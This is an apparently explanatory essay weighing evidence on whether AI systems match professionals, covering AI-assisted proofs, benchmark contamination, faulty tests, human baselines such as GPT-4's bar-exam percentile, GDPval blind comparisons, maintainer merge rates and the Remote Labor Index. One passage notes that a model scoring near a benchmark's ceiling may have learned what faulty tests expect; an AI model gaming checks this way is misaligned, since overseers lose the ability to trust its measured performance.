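- **Riemann hypothesis.** On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude. Lean's standard library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof was a proof of exactly that statement. The organisations behind Lean and its library certified the result the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
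- **Navier–Stokes.** OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.
- **Yang–Mills.** OpenAI claimed to have proved the first half of this problem, and a committee of physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, replies that the official description of the prize explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence proof that OpenAI produced.

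The Riemann proof is the most secure of the three, but it was the joint work of a human expert and an AI system. Alpöge chose a promising approach and directed the project, although he says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is evidence that an expert with AI can prove what no expert had proved without it.

OpenAI's 372 groups of results are also weak evidence of how often its model succeeds. The company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results that it judged significant enough. If each group answered one problem, the published results would cover about 9% of the problems, but OpenAI may have left out solutions that it found less interesting. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. Some of the questions were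 so specific that several mathematicians doubted that a person had thought of them, so these problems may have been unsolved only because nobody had tried them.

Even after these deductions, many of the results are probably correct, and a median research mathematician would not have found them in three years. This is evidence that AI systems outperform professional mathematicians at one part of their work. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had already described the results of earlier months as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions. But an existence proof doesn't show how likely a system is to succeed on the next problem, which the client needs to know for most paid work.

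### Contamination

If a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, the model may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Developers train models on so much text that they cannot always tell whether this has happened.

When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on its ARC-AGI grid puzzles, the prompt represented colours only by numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI. In its reasoning, the model still wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code the puzzles use, so it must have seen many of them before.

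The foundation scores models on puzzles that it keeps private, so the model had not necessarily seen the answers. The foundation suspects that it had trained on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of these, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning. The private puzzles are then new only in their details. The foundation does not know whether any developer did this deliberately.

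FrontierMath's ownership raises a similar concern, because OpenAI funded much of the set and has access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch withholds some solutions. Astra missed only one Tier 4 problem, so it must have solved nearly all the Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

Results on newer tests make memorised answers an even less likely explanation. The foundation deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, and scores still rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months, even in the standard harness. The FrontierMath Erdős conjectures had no known solutions, and by the end of October, Epoch had not evaluated any model whose training data could have included a solution.

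Practice on similar tasks is harder to rule out. A developer could train a model on thousands of home-made games with hidden rules. Chollet's objection that training can produce skill without general ability would then apply even to ARC-AGI-3, which he helped to design.

### Faulty questions

A test can also be wrong about which answers are right. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model writes a fix, and the fix passes if the software then passes a set of hidden tests. (Whether the people who maintain the software would accept the fix is a separate matter.)

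In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 coding benchmark problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

FrontierMath had a similar flaw, even though professional mathematicians wrote it. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

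Errors of this kind usually make AI systems look worse than they are, because correct answers get no credit. They also limit the score a model can earn by solving the problems correctly. If 16% of the tests reject good work, a score of 95% is suspicious, because the model may have learned what the faulty tests expect. Small differences between models near that limit mean very little.

However, faulty questions cannot explain the rise in scores. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 problems less than three months after Epoch released them. FrontierMath Erdős has no answer key that could contain errors, because Lean checks the proofs. Bloom reviewed the formal statements that Epoch produced by machine, and most of the others came from a public library.

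### Whether the tests measure what matters

A test with new questions and a perfect answer key can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts recorded how each benchmark defined an ability, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

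Many of the benchmarks did badly on basic points:

- About 78% defined the ability that they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while about 41% used at least some tasks that the researchers had made up for the purpose.
- Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.
- About 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 32% compared the models with a human baseline.

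An exam that is well designed for humans can miss a weakness that only models have. For example, students take the AIME, an American mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on the exam therefore does not predict how it handles larger numbers.

When two experts judged the same paper for the review, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also stops in 2024, before most of the tests in the table above came out. Still, some of the same faults persist in newer tests. The University of Sydney (2026) notes that mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and advises people who work in writing, project management or customer service that the exam is almost no help in choosing a model that would suit them.

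Defenders of the tests can again point out that models soon did well on new ones, including some with private questions. If models had merely learned the peculiarities of old exams, they should have taken longer to do well on each new one. Their rapid progress on chemistry questions, programming contests, grid puzzles and research mathematics suggests that something fairly general has improved.

But nearly all of these tests set fully stated problems whose solutions a computer or an expert can mark. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current reasoning models do best under these conditions, where they have enough knowledge of a field and developers can train them on exact feedback about which answers are correct. If so, models will also quickly learn to do well on a new test of the same type, but may take much longer to learn a job in which nobody can mark the answer.

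ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence against this explanation, because players have to discover the goal for themselves. Even there, the goal is set before the player starts and does not change during the level. ARC Prize says the games are deterministic and closed-ended and do not represent the complexity of the real world. By contrast, a designer whose client dislikes the first draft but cannot explain why has to work out a goal that the client may not have settled on yet.

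## How the human scores are obtained

The human scores for tests such as GPQA and ARC-AGI-2 are measurements too. Researchers choose whom to recruit, what instructions and time limit to give them, and how much to pay them. Each of these choices can raise or lower the score that an AI system has to beat.

In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to assess how well 115 human baselines were designed, run and reported. The checklist follows recommendations they drew from earlier work on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, which studies how to use evidence such as test scores to infer abilities that can't be observed directly. They concluded that existing methods are "neither sufficiently rigorous nor sufficiently well-documented" to measure the difference between people and AI reliably, although claims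 of superhuman performance are common.

Readers can't tell whether a badly documented human baseline is accurate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites Wei and colleagues for a typical case, in which a developer reports that a model scored "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, but its items on human baselines would suit almost any test. The table combines them with recommendations from Burnell and colleagues.

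| What researchers should do | Why it matters | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the people and how they recruited them | Students or online volunteers may score very differently from practitioners | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Give people and AI the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools | Otherwise the conditions could explain the gap | Burnell and colleagues |
| Describe any remaining differences between the two tests | Readers can then judge which side they favour | McCaslin and colleagues |
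| Explain how they got people to perform well | Bored or hurried people score below their ability | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Estimate the uncertainty of each score | A small lead may be due to chance | Burnell and colleagues |
| If there is no human baseline, explain why and offer another comparison | Readers will otherwise guess how people would have done | McCaslin and colleagues |

*AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, describes its human baseline in some detail. The researchers tested 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. Participants could use calculators and translation software but not search engines or chatbots. The researchers told them to expect up to five hours of work and paid $70 to those whose answers passed quality checks. For anyone who took the full five hours, that is $14 an hour, which is low pay for an engineer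 in a rich country.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, about the 10th percentile. Half the exam's points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where OpenAI's 90th percentile figure for GPT-4 came from. OpenAI cited no source, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. A chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, a very similar exam, puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower as a group. On the Illinois charts, the median score was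 about 264 in February and 282 in July.

Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score and changed the people he compared it with.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

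For the last two rows, he estimated the spread of scores from published averages and pass rates, assuming that they followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). Simple arithmetic explains the drop from the 62nd percentile to the 45th. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 did better than 62% of all first-time candidates, so among every 100 it beat the 31 who failed and another 31 who passed. That is 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead.)

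The last row comes closest to a comparison with competent professionals, because people who fail the exam generally can't practise law. But those who passed are mostly new lawyers, and the median practising lawyer may do better or worse on the exam. The essay result matters most for legal work, since lawyers write arguments and seldom answer multiple-choice questions, but it is a rough estimate. Martínez left out everyone with an essay score below 135, which treats them all as having failed, although some would have passed thanks to good multiple-choice answers. He concedes that this assumption is implausible.

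GPT-4's essay score is uncertain too. Official graders follow a detailed rubric, train for the work and practise on a shared set of essays until their scores agree. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays reported no rubric and no training as bar examiners. They compared the essays with Maryland's published "good" answers, whose scores are unknown. They also knew at first which essays were GPT-4's, although independent lawyers who later graded samples without knowing this gave scores at least as high. Martínez calculates that if the true essay score was nine points lower, GPT-4's essay percentile among those who passed would fall from the 15th to below the 5th.

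GPT-4 still passed, with 28 points to spare, and it did far better than GPT-3.5 by every comparison. The score and the chart were both correct, but the claim based on them was misleading because the chart described the wrong people. Much better models have since replaced GPT-4, but the same mistake is possible with any model.

### The average person and the panel

ARC-AGI-2 has much better human data than most tests, but the data can support opposite conclusions about the same AI score. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports testing 407 people on candidate puzzles. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for each task they solved.

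On average, nine or ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task. ARC Prize excluded tasks that fewer than two people could solve in two attempts (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). When it launched the test, it published a human score of 100% for a panel in which at least two people solved each task, and 60% for the average test-taker (ARC Prize, 2025).

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, almost 25 points above the average test-taker's 60% and about 15 points below the panel's 100%. With any AI score between those two, a journalist could truthfully write either that AI had overtaken people or that it had not, depending on which human score they used.

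The panel's score is 100% by construction, because the foundation threw out the tasks on which the panel failed. But a panel would do very well even without this selection. Suppose that ten people each have a 60% chance of solving a task, that every task is equally hard, and that one person's success does not depend on another's. The chance that at least two of them solve it is

1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.998.

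So ten people who each score 60% would produce a panel score of 99.8%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but a high panel score doesn't require any member to score near 100%.

A panel of this kind also differs from a team. The foundation already knew the solutions and only counted how many people had found them, so the members never had to agree on an answer. Ten colleagues in an office would have to work out which of their answers was right.

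The panel score does show whether people can solve the tasks at all, which matters because a task that nobody can solve might be broken. *H-ARC* (2024) reports similar evidence for ARC-AGI-1, the earlier version of the puzzles. Ten online participants tried each task, and at least one of them solved 98.8% of the tasks. The study treats this as evidence that human intelligence can in principle solve any of them, and notes that the figure would probably be higher with 1,000 people per task. This is reasonable evidence of what people are capable of, but it doesn't show how a typical person would do, because the score can rise just by having more people try each task.

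Chollet and colleagues counted any task that a person looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who glanced at a hard puzzle and moved on could lower the human average. Participants had 90 minutes and were paid $5 per solution, which encouraged them to skip hard tasks. Chollet and colleagues also give success rates of 62%, 66% and 75%, depending on which attempts they count and how they combine them. Deep Think's score is higher than all three, so it beats the average person whichever rate is used.

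An able individual may be much harder to beat than the average person. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, while ARC Prize reports a human average of 64.2% on the public tasks, which were, if anything, easier.

The same disagreement arose over research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty strong mathematics students and specialists formed eight teams and had four and a half hours, with internet access, to solve 23 problems. OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini scored 22%. It beat the average team but not the eight teams' combined score, which counted every problem that at least one team had solved.

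ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation changed the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player. Together with a higher cap on level scores, this raised human and AI results by only about half a percentage point.

### How large a lead has to be

A small group leaves a lot of room for chance. Suppose that 10 people average 70% on a test and that their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, which means that individuals typically differ from the average by about that much. Another 10 people would probably produce a somewhat different average. The standard error estimates how much such averages vary:

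standard error = 15 / √10 ≈ 4.7 points.

For a group of ten, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.26 standard errors either side of the average, or 10.7 points. The average of the whole population could therefore plausibly be anywhere between 59% and 81%. An AI system that scored 75% would be five points above the group's average, but it could easily be worse than the average person. It would need a lead of about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

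That assumes that the AI's score is exact, which it rarely is. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can produce wildly different results when it repeats the same task, especially a complex one with many steps. If the AI's average over several runs has a standard error of 4 points, the combined standard error is

√(4.7² + 4²) ≈ 6.2 points,

and the necessary lead grows to about 13 points.

Testing more people reduces the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many. With the same spread of scores and an exact AI score, each group of 12 in AwarenessBench would require a lead of about 9.5 points, while a group of 100 would require about 3. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends that human baselines "should themselves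 be statistically robust". Many leads of a few points over a dozen people would not meet this standard.

A large enough lead still shows only that the AI beats the human average. In the example, if scores follow a normal distribution, about 23% of people would outperform a system that scored 81%. Burnell and colleagues would therefore report the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms. With ten people, this percentage can only change in steps of ten points. The best score in the sample can depend on one unusually gifted volunteer, and Burnell and colleagues are also wary of using it as the standard because its uncertainty is hard to estimate.

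These calculations assume that the researchers drew people at random from the population they want to study. If they recruited the wrong people, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but for the wrong population. The Illinois chart described the candidates who took the exam that February, so it had hardly any sampling error, yet it still made GPT-4 look much better than it was.

### Poorly tested people and poorly tested models

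Low pay and little time can make people score below their ability. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) reports on 517 people who explored small grid worlds online. Their scores varied greatly, often because some people tried less hard than others. The researchers therefore used the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each problem as the score of an "average engaged human".

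That choice keeps people who barely tried from setting the standard, but it also favours people who were lucky or unusually good at a particular problem. The human score could come from a different person for each problem, so perhaps no participant did that well overall. Paying for correct answers might have separated effort from ability better, though ARC-AGI-2 shows that payment can also encourage people to skip hard problems.

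Martínez notes that lawyers gain little professionally from scoring far above the pass mark on the bar exam, so even some serious candidates may prepare only enough to pass. People may also take tests without the resources they normally rely on, as when doctors diagnose cases without their usual reference works.

Careless testing can lower a model's score just as much. Martínez gave GPT-4 the bar exam's multiple-choice questions with two different prompts. It got 70.9% right when simply told to answer the question, and 79.5% right with a detailed prompt that included worked examples. The change of prompt alone moved it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who had passed the exam. A model will also score below its ability if it has no tools, is allowed too little computation, or has a safeguard that makes it refuse some questions.

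Evaluators can also overdo elicitation. If they keep adjusting a prompt until a model does well on particular questions, its score on those questions will be too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. Human participants seldom get comparable preparation. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, for example, they completed a short tutorial on the interface.

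Errors in the human and AI scores don't reliably cancel out, so it helps to check which side the test conditions favoured. If an AI system narrowly beats unpaid volunteers who had ten minutes, a better human baseline could reverse the result. But if the system had a plain prompt and a small budget, and still beat well-paid specialists who had their usual tools and plenty of time, its true lead is probably larger than the measured one.

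## Blind comparisons of AI work with professionals' work

Another way to compare AI systems with professionals is to give both the same task and ask another professional whose result is better. The judge needs no answer key, so this method works for tasks with no single right answer, such as making a slide deck or writing a nursing care plan.

OpenAI built the best-known test of this kind, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe in *GDPval*. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), because the tasks come from the parts of the American economy that contribute most to it. The test works as follows:

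1. **Occupations.** The researchers took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. Within each, they chose the four or five mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, accountants, registered nurses, film editors, concierges and private detectives.
2. **Tasks.** Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the finished work that the professional produced in response.
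3. **Review.** Other experts checked each task about five times on average, to make sure that it was realistic and that a colleague could do it with the information given.
4. **The AI's attempt.** A model receives the request and the files and returns finished work. It cannot ask questions or revise after feedback.
5. **Judging.** An expert from the same occupation sees the request and the unlabelled pieces of work, and ranks them. This takes more than an hour per comparison.

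The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a branded PDF that shows colleagues how to enter reservations.

The published results use a subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. In the first round, each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

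The professionals were probably better than the median in their occupations. They needed at least four years' experience and a record of promotion, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. So a system that only matches them would probably beat the median professional on the same tasks.

### Results and what they mean

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, in September 2025. Judges rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's (a win or tie). In December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported a rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, again with human experts as judges. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That announcement doesn't specify whether the judges were people, and it doesn't separate wins from ties. OpenAI runs the test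 and sells some of the models, although its original results ranked a competitor's model first.

It is tempting to treat 50% as the point at which AI equals the professionals. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 poster on *GDPval* does this when it describes several models as above the "50% parity line". But a tie counts in favour of both sides, so two equally good experts would each score more than 50%. If judges call a share t of the comparisons ties, each expert wins half of the rest, and

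win-or-tie rate = (1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2.

This is 50% with no ties and 60% with 20% ties. OpenAI published enough detail about three models to calculate the figure for each.

| Model | Wins or ties | Wins only | Ties | Rate for an equally good expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 3.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 21.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 14.1% | 57.1% |

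GPT-5.2 Thinking was therefore about 10 points above parity, not 21, as it would be if parity were 50%. In OpenAI's results with no ties, where parity is 50%, the model scored 61.0%. It still did better than the professionals, but by a smaller margin than the headline figure implies.

Counting ties together with wins also makes progress look faster. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the win-or-tie rate rose by 32 points, but the share of outright wins rose by only 14. With no ties, the rise was 24 points. OpenAI doesn't explain why ties became so much more common. Epoch AI charts only wins by default, which understates AI performance, because an expert compared with an equally able expert would win only 39% of the time if they tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking did.

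OpenAI did not publish separate win and tie rates for GPT-5.5, but the model lost only 15.1% of its comparisons. If it were only equal to the professionals, it would also have won 15.1%, and judges would have called almost 70% of comparisons ties. That is very unlikely, so if the judging was as good as before, GPT-5.5 was almost certainly better than the professionals on these tasks.

### How far the judges agree

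Pairs of experts who judged the same work scored 71% for agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues gave full credit when both experts reached the same verdict, half credit when one called a tie and the other chose a winner, and none when they chose opposite winners. Judges who tossed coins to choose a winner would score 50%, so personal taste could have affected many of the experts' verdicts. The experts considered style, layout and relevance as well as accuracy.

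A simplified model shows how this disagreement affects the results. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, that there are no ties, and that each judge independently recognises the better piece with probability p. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, which gives p ≈ 0.82.

An AI system that was better on every task would then win only 82% of its comparisons, and one that was worse on every task would still win 18%. Disagreement between judges therefore pulls win rates towards 50%, and averaging over more judges doesn't remove the effect. In practice, the size of the effect varies, because judges agree more when one piece is obviously worse, as the weakest models' work often was. But a system's lead or deficit against the professionals may be larger than its win rate suggests.

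The comparisons were also not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok, from xAI, occasionally called itself Grok. A judge who recognised the AI's work might have marked it down out of distrust or been impressed that a machine could do it.

Because expert judging is slow and expensive, OpenAI trained an automated grader. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. However, the grader is a version of GPT-5, and language models often favour their own output. It also agreed with people less often about work by OpenAI's more capable models. OpenAI said in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that the grader was not yet reliable enough to replace experts.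 An automated score for a new OpenAI model is therefore weaker evidence than a score from experts, particularly when the lead is small.

Other organisations reuse the tasks with different scoring. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, rates them using Elo, the system used to rank chess players. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took far fewer steps per task (24 compared with Sol's 45), which may partly explain its lower rating. A model can therefore be far better than its predecessor at unfamiliar games but slightly worse at office work, though the difference in their Elo ratings doesn't show whether either of them beats a professional.

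### Rare but serious errors

A win-or-tie rate doesn't show how bad the losses were, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost. Most often, the experts judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for errors such as insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or suggesting something that would cause physical harm.

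Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 2% of all its work was catastrophic by this measure. Even that small share could outweigh the savings from using AI. Suppose a firm gives an AI system 100 tasks and saves $300 on each, or $30,000 in total. If two of the results cause $20,000 of damage each, the firm ends up $10,000 worse off, even if judges preferred the AI's work on the other 98 tasks.

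Professionals make terrible mistakes too, but the experts rated only the GPT-5 work that lost, so there is no human rate to compare with the 2%. OpenAI's announcements of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't include an updated figure. GDPval is therefore much better evidence about the typical quality of AI work than about whether AI is as safe to rely on as a professional.

A firm can check the AI's work, but that takes time. OpenAI's estimate that leading models did GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts leaves this time out. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens when an expert reviews each result and redoes the task whenever the AI's work isn't good enough. On average, the professional needed 404 minutes to do a task and an expert needed 109 minutes to judge the AI's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so the expected time was

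4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

That is only 1.12 times faster than having the professional do everything. Even if GPT-5 had won every time, the time spent on review would have kept the gain below four times. The calculation somewhat understates the gain from using AI, because it includes no time for checking the professional's work, which many firms would also check.

### File formats

In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 did better than the other models on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did best on plain text. GPT-5 made fewer mistakes in following instructions but lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares.

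Patwardhan and colleagues then used a longer prompt to instruct GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect every page before submitting the files. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The win rate rose by about five percentage points.

Judges can fairly penalise black squares in a file, since a client would be right to complain about them. But the squares reflect the software that made the file more than the model's grasp of accounting or law, and a developer can fix them quickly. Some of the rise in scores since September 2025 may therefore come from better files. GPT-5.2 Thinking had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 did not, and OpenAI advertised its improved spreadsheets and presentations. The occupations also differ between file formats, so a low score on slides could partly reflect harder tasks.

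### What the tasks leave out

GDPval is the strongest evidence so far for Reading 2, that AI matches or beats the median professional on most of the separate tasks in many desk jobs. But its 220 tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists for these jobs. With five tasks per occupation, one task can change an occupation's result by 20 points, so the test is weak evidence about any single occupation, such as law or nursing.

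OpenAI also excluded work that may be harder for AI, namely tasks that depend on proprietary software, private personal data, conversations with other people, or a lot of unwritten workplace knowledge. The requests include all the context the work needs, although expert graders said 89% were about as clear as real requests.

To test how much this context mattered, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length. The shorter versions no longer told the model where to find particular data, how to approach the problem or exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and it had most trouble working out the missing context. The researchers didn't run the same test on professionals. They might also have done worse, though professionals could normally ask a colleague.

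### Whether a manager would accept the work

Most everyday work doesn't have to be as good as that of an expert with 14 years' experience. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) instead asked workers with relevant job experience whether a manager would accept an AI's output as it was. The July 2026 version of the study covers 41 models and 12,078 examples of work, representing more than 6,000 O*NET tasks. Five models attempted each example, and the workers rated each answer from 1 to 9.

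| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | needs editing or redoing | 40.0% |
| 7 | usable without edits, meets the minimum | 10.3% |
| 8 | usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 9 | usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

In the July figures, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient and 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, so only about one in ten was merely sufficient. The larger problem was the 40% that needed more work. These figures don't fit Fortune's description of the preliminary results in April, when it ran a headline saying that AI was mostly "just 'minimally sufficient'" and compared it to a disenchanted intern.

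The totals include small and old models, so they understate what the best ones could do. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of leading models' answers that were minimally sufficient rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The success rate varied between fields, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% for the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair jobs. It fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took ten times as long.

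Other features of the study favour the AI. Mertens and colleagues first used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model would save at least 10% of the time, so the results don't apply to office work in general. Each request contained all the necessary information, and the models never had to open a file or talk to anyone. Their answers were limited to 700 words, which may have hurt them on tasks that needed a longer answer, but also means the study didn't test whether they could produce a long report or a working spreadsheet.

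### Whether maintainers would merge the code

An output can pass an automated check and still be unacceptable to the person who has to use it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of this problem in programming. It used SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that scores code fixes with hidden tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) and decided whether they would merge each one, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

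The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Standards change and reviewers differ, so even good work isn't always accepted. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the merge rate averaged about 24 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. Roughly half the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the software or failed to fix the original problem. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found tests that rejected correct fixes, so the automated score can be too low as well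 as too high.

METR doesn't conclude that AI can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no chance to revise, while the human patches had already been through maintainer review, where programmers usually improve their code in response to comments. The study therefore isn't a fair contest between programmers and AI. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems with style and project conventions. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

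The conditions also differed from normal reviewing. The maintainers didn't have their usual automated checks, and they might have recognised some of the human patches. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models because they had not been asked to write any. METR also found signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than automated scores, but the result depended on which models it included.

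The 68% acceptance rate also affects how to read the MIT study, because its workers rated only AI answers. If managers would accept 95% of a competent employee's work without edits, an AI rate of 60% or 70% is much lower. If they would accept only 70%, the best models of late 2025 had already matched competent employees on these tasks.

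## Whole projects carried out from brief to delivery

GDPval and the MIT study both divide work into separate tasks, but clients often pay for a whole project. Someone who hires an interior designer online wants floor plans, a 3D model and realistic pictures that all show the same room. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on projects of this kind. It contains 240, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients.

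The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. On average, they had worked 2,341 hours on the platform. Each project consists of the brief, the files the freelancer worked from, and the finished work. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

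An AI system receives the brief and the files and may not ask questions. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The AI's version passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it. The judges overlook small flaws if the freelancer's work has similar ones, but a single flaw that makes the work unusable fails it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

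Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all the early AI work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree

0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1%

of the time. The researchers' own checks are more convincing. They re-examined every AI success, and when two of them judged a random sample of 50 comparisons again, they found no work that the judges had wrongly rejected. Outsiders can't repeat these checks on most of the projects, since 230 of the 240 are private to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, an entry in its catalogue of benchmarks, carries the label "Not enough info".

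### From 2.5% to 41.3%

When the index came out in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, completed six projects. The best systems now complete many more.

| Results published | System | Automation rate | Projects (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
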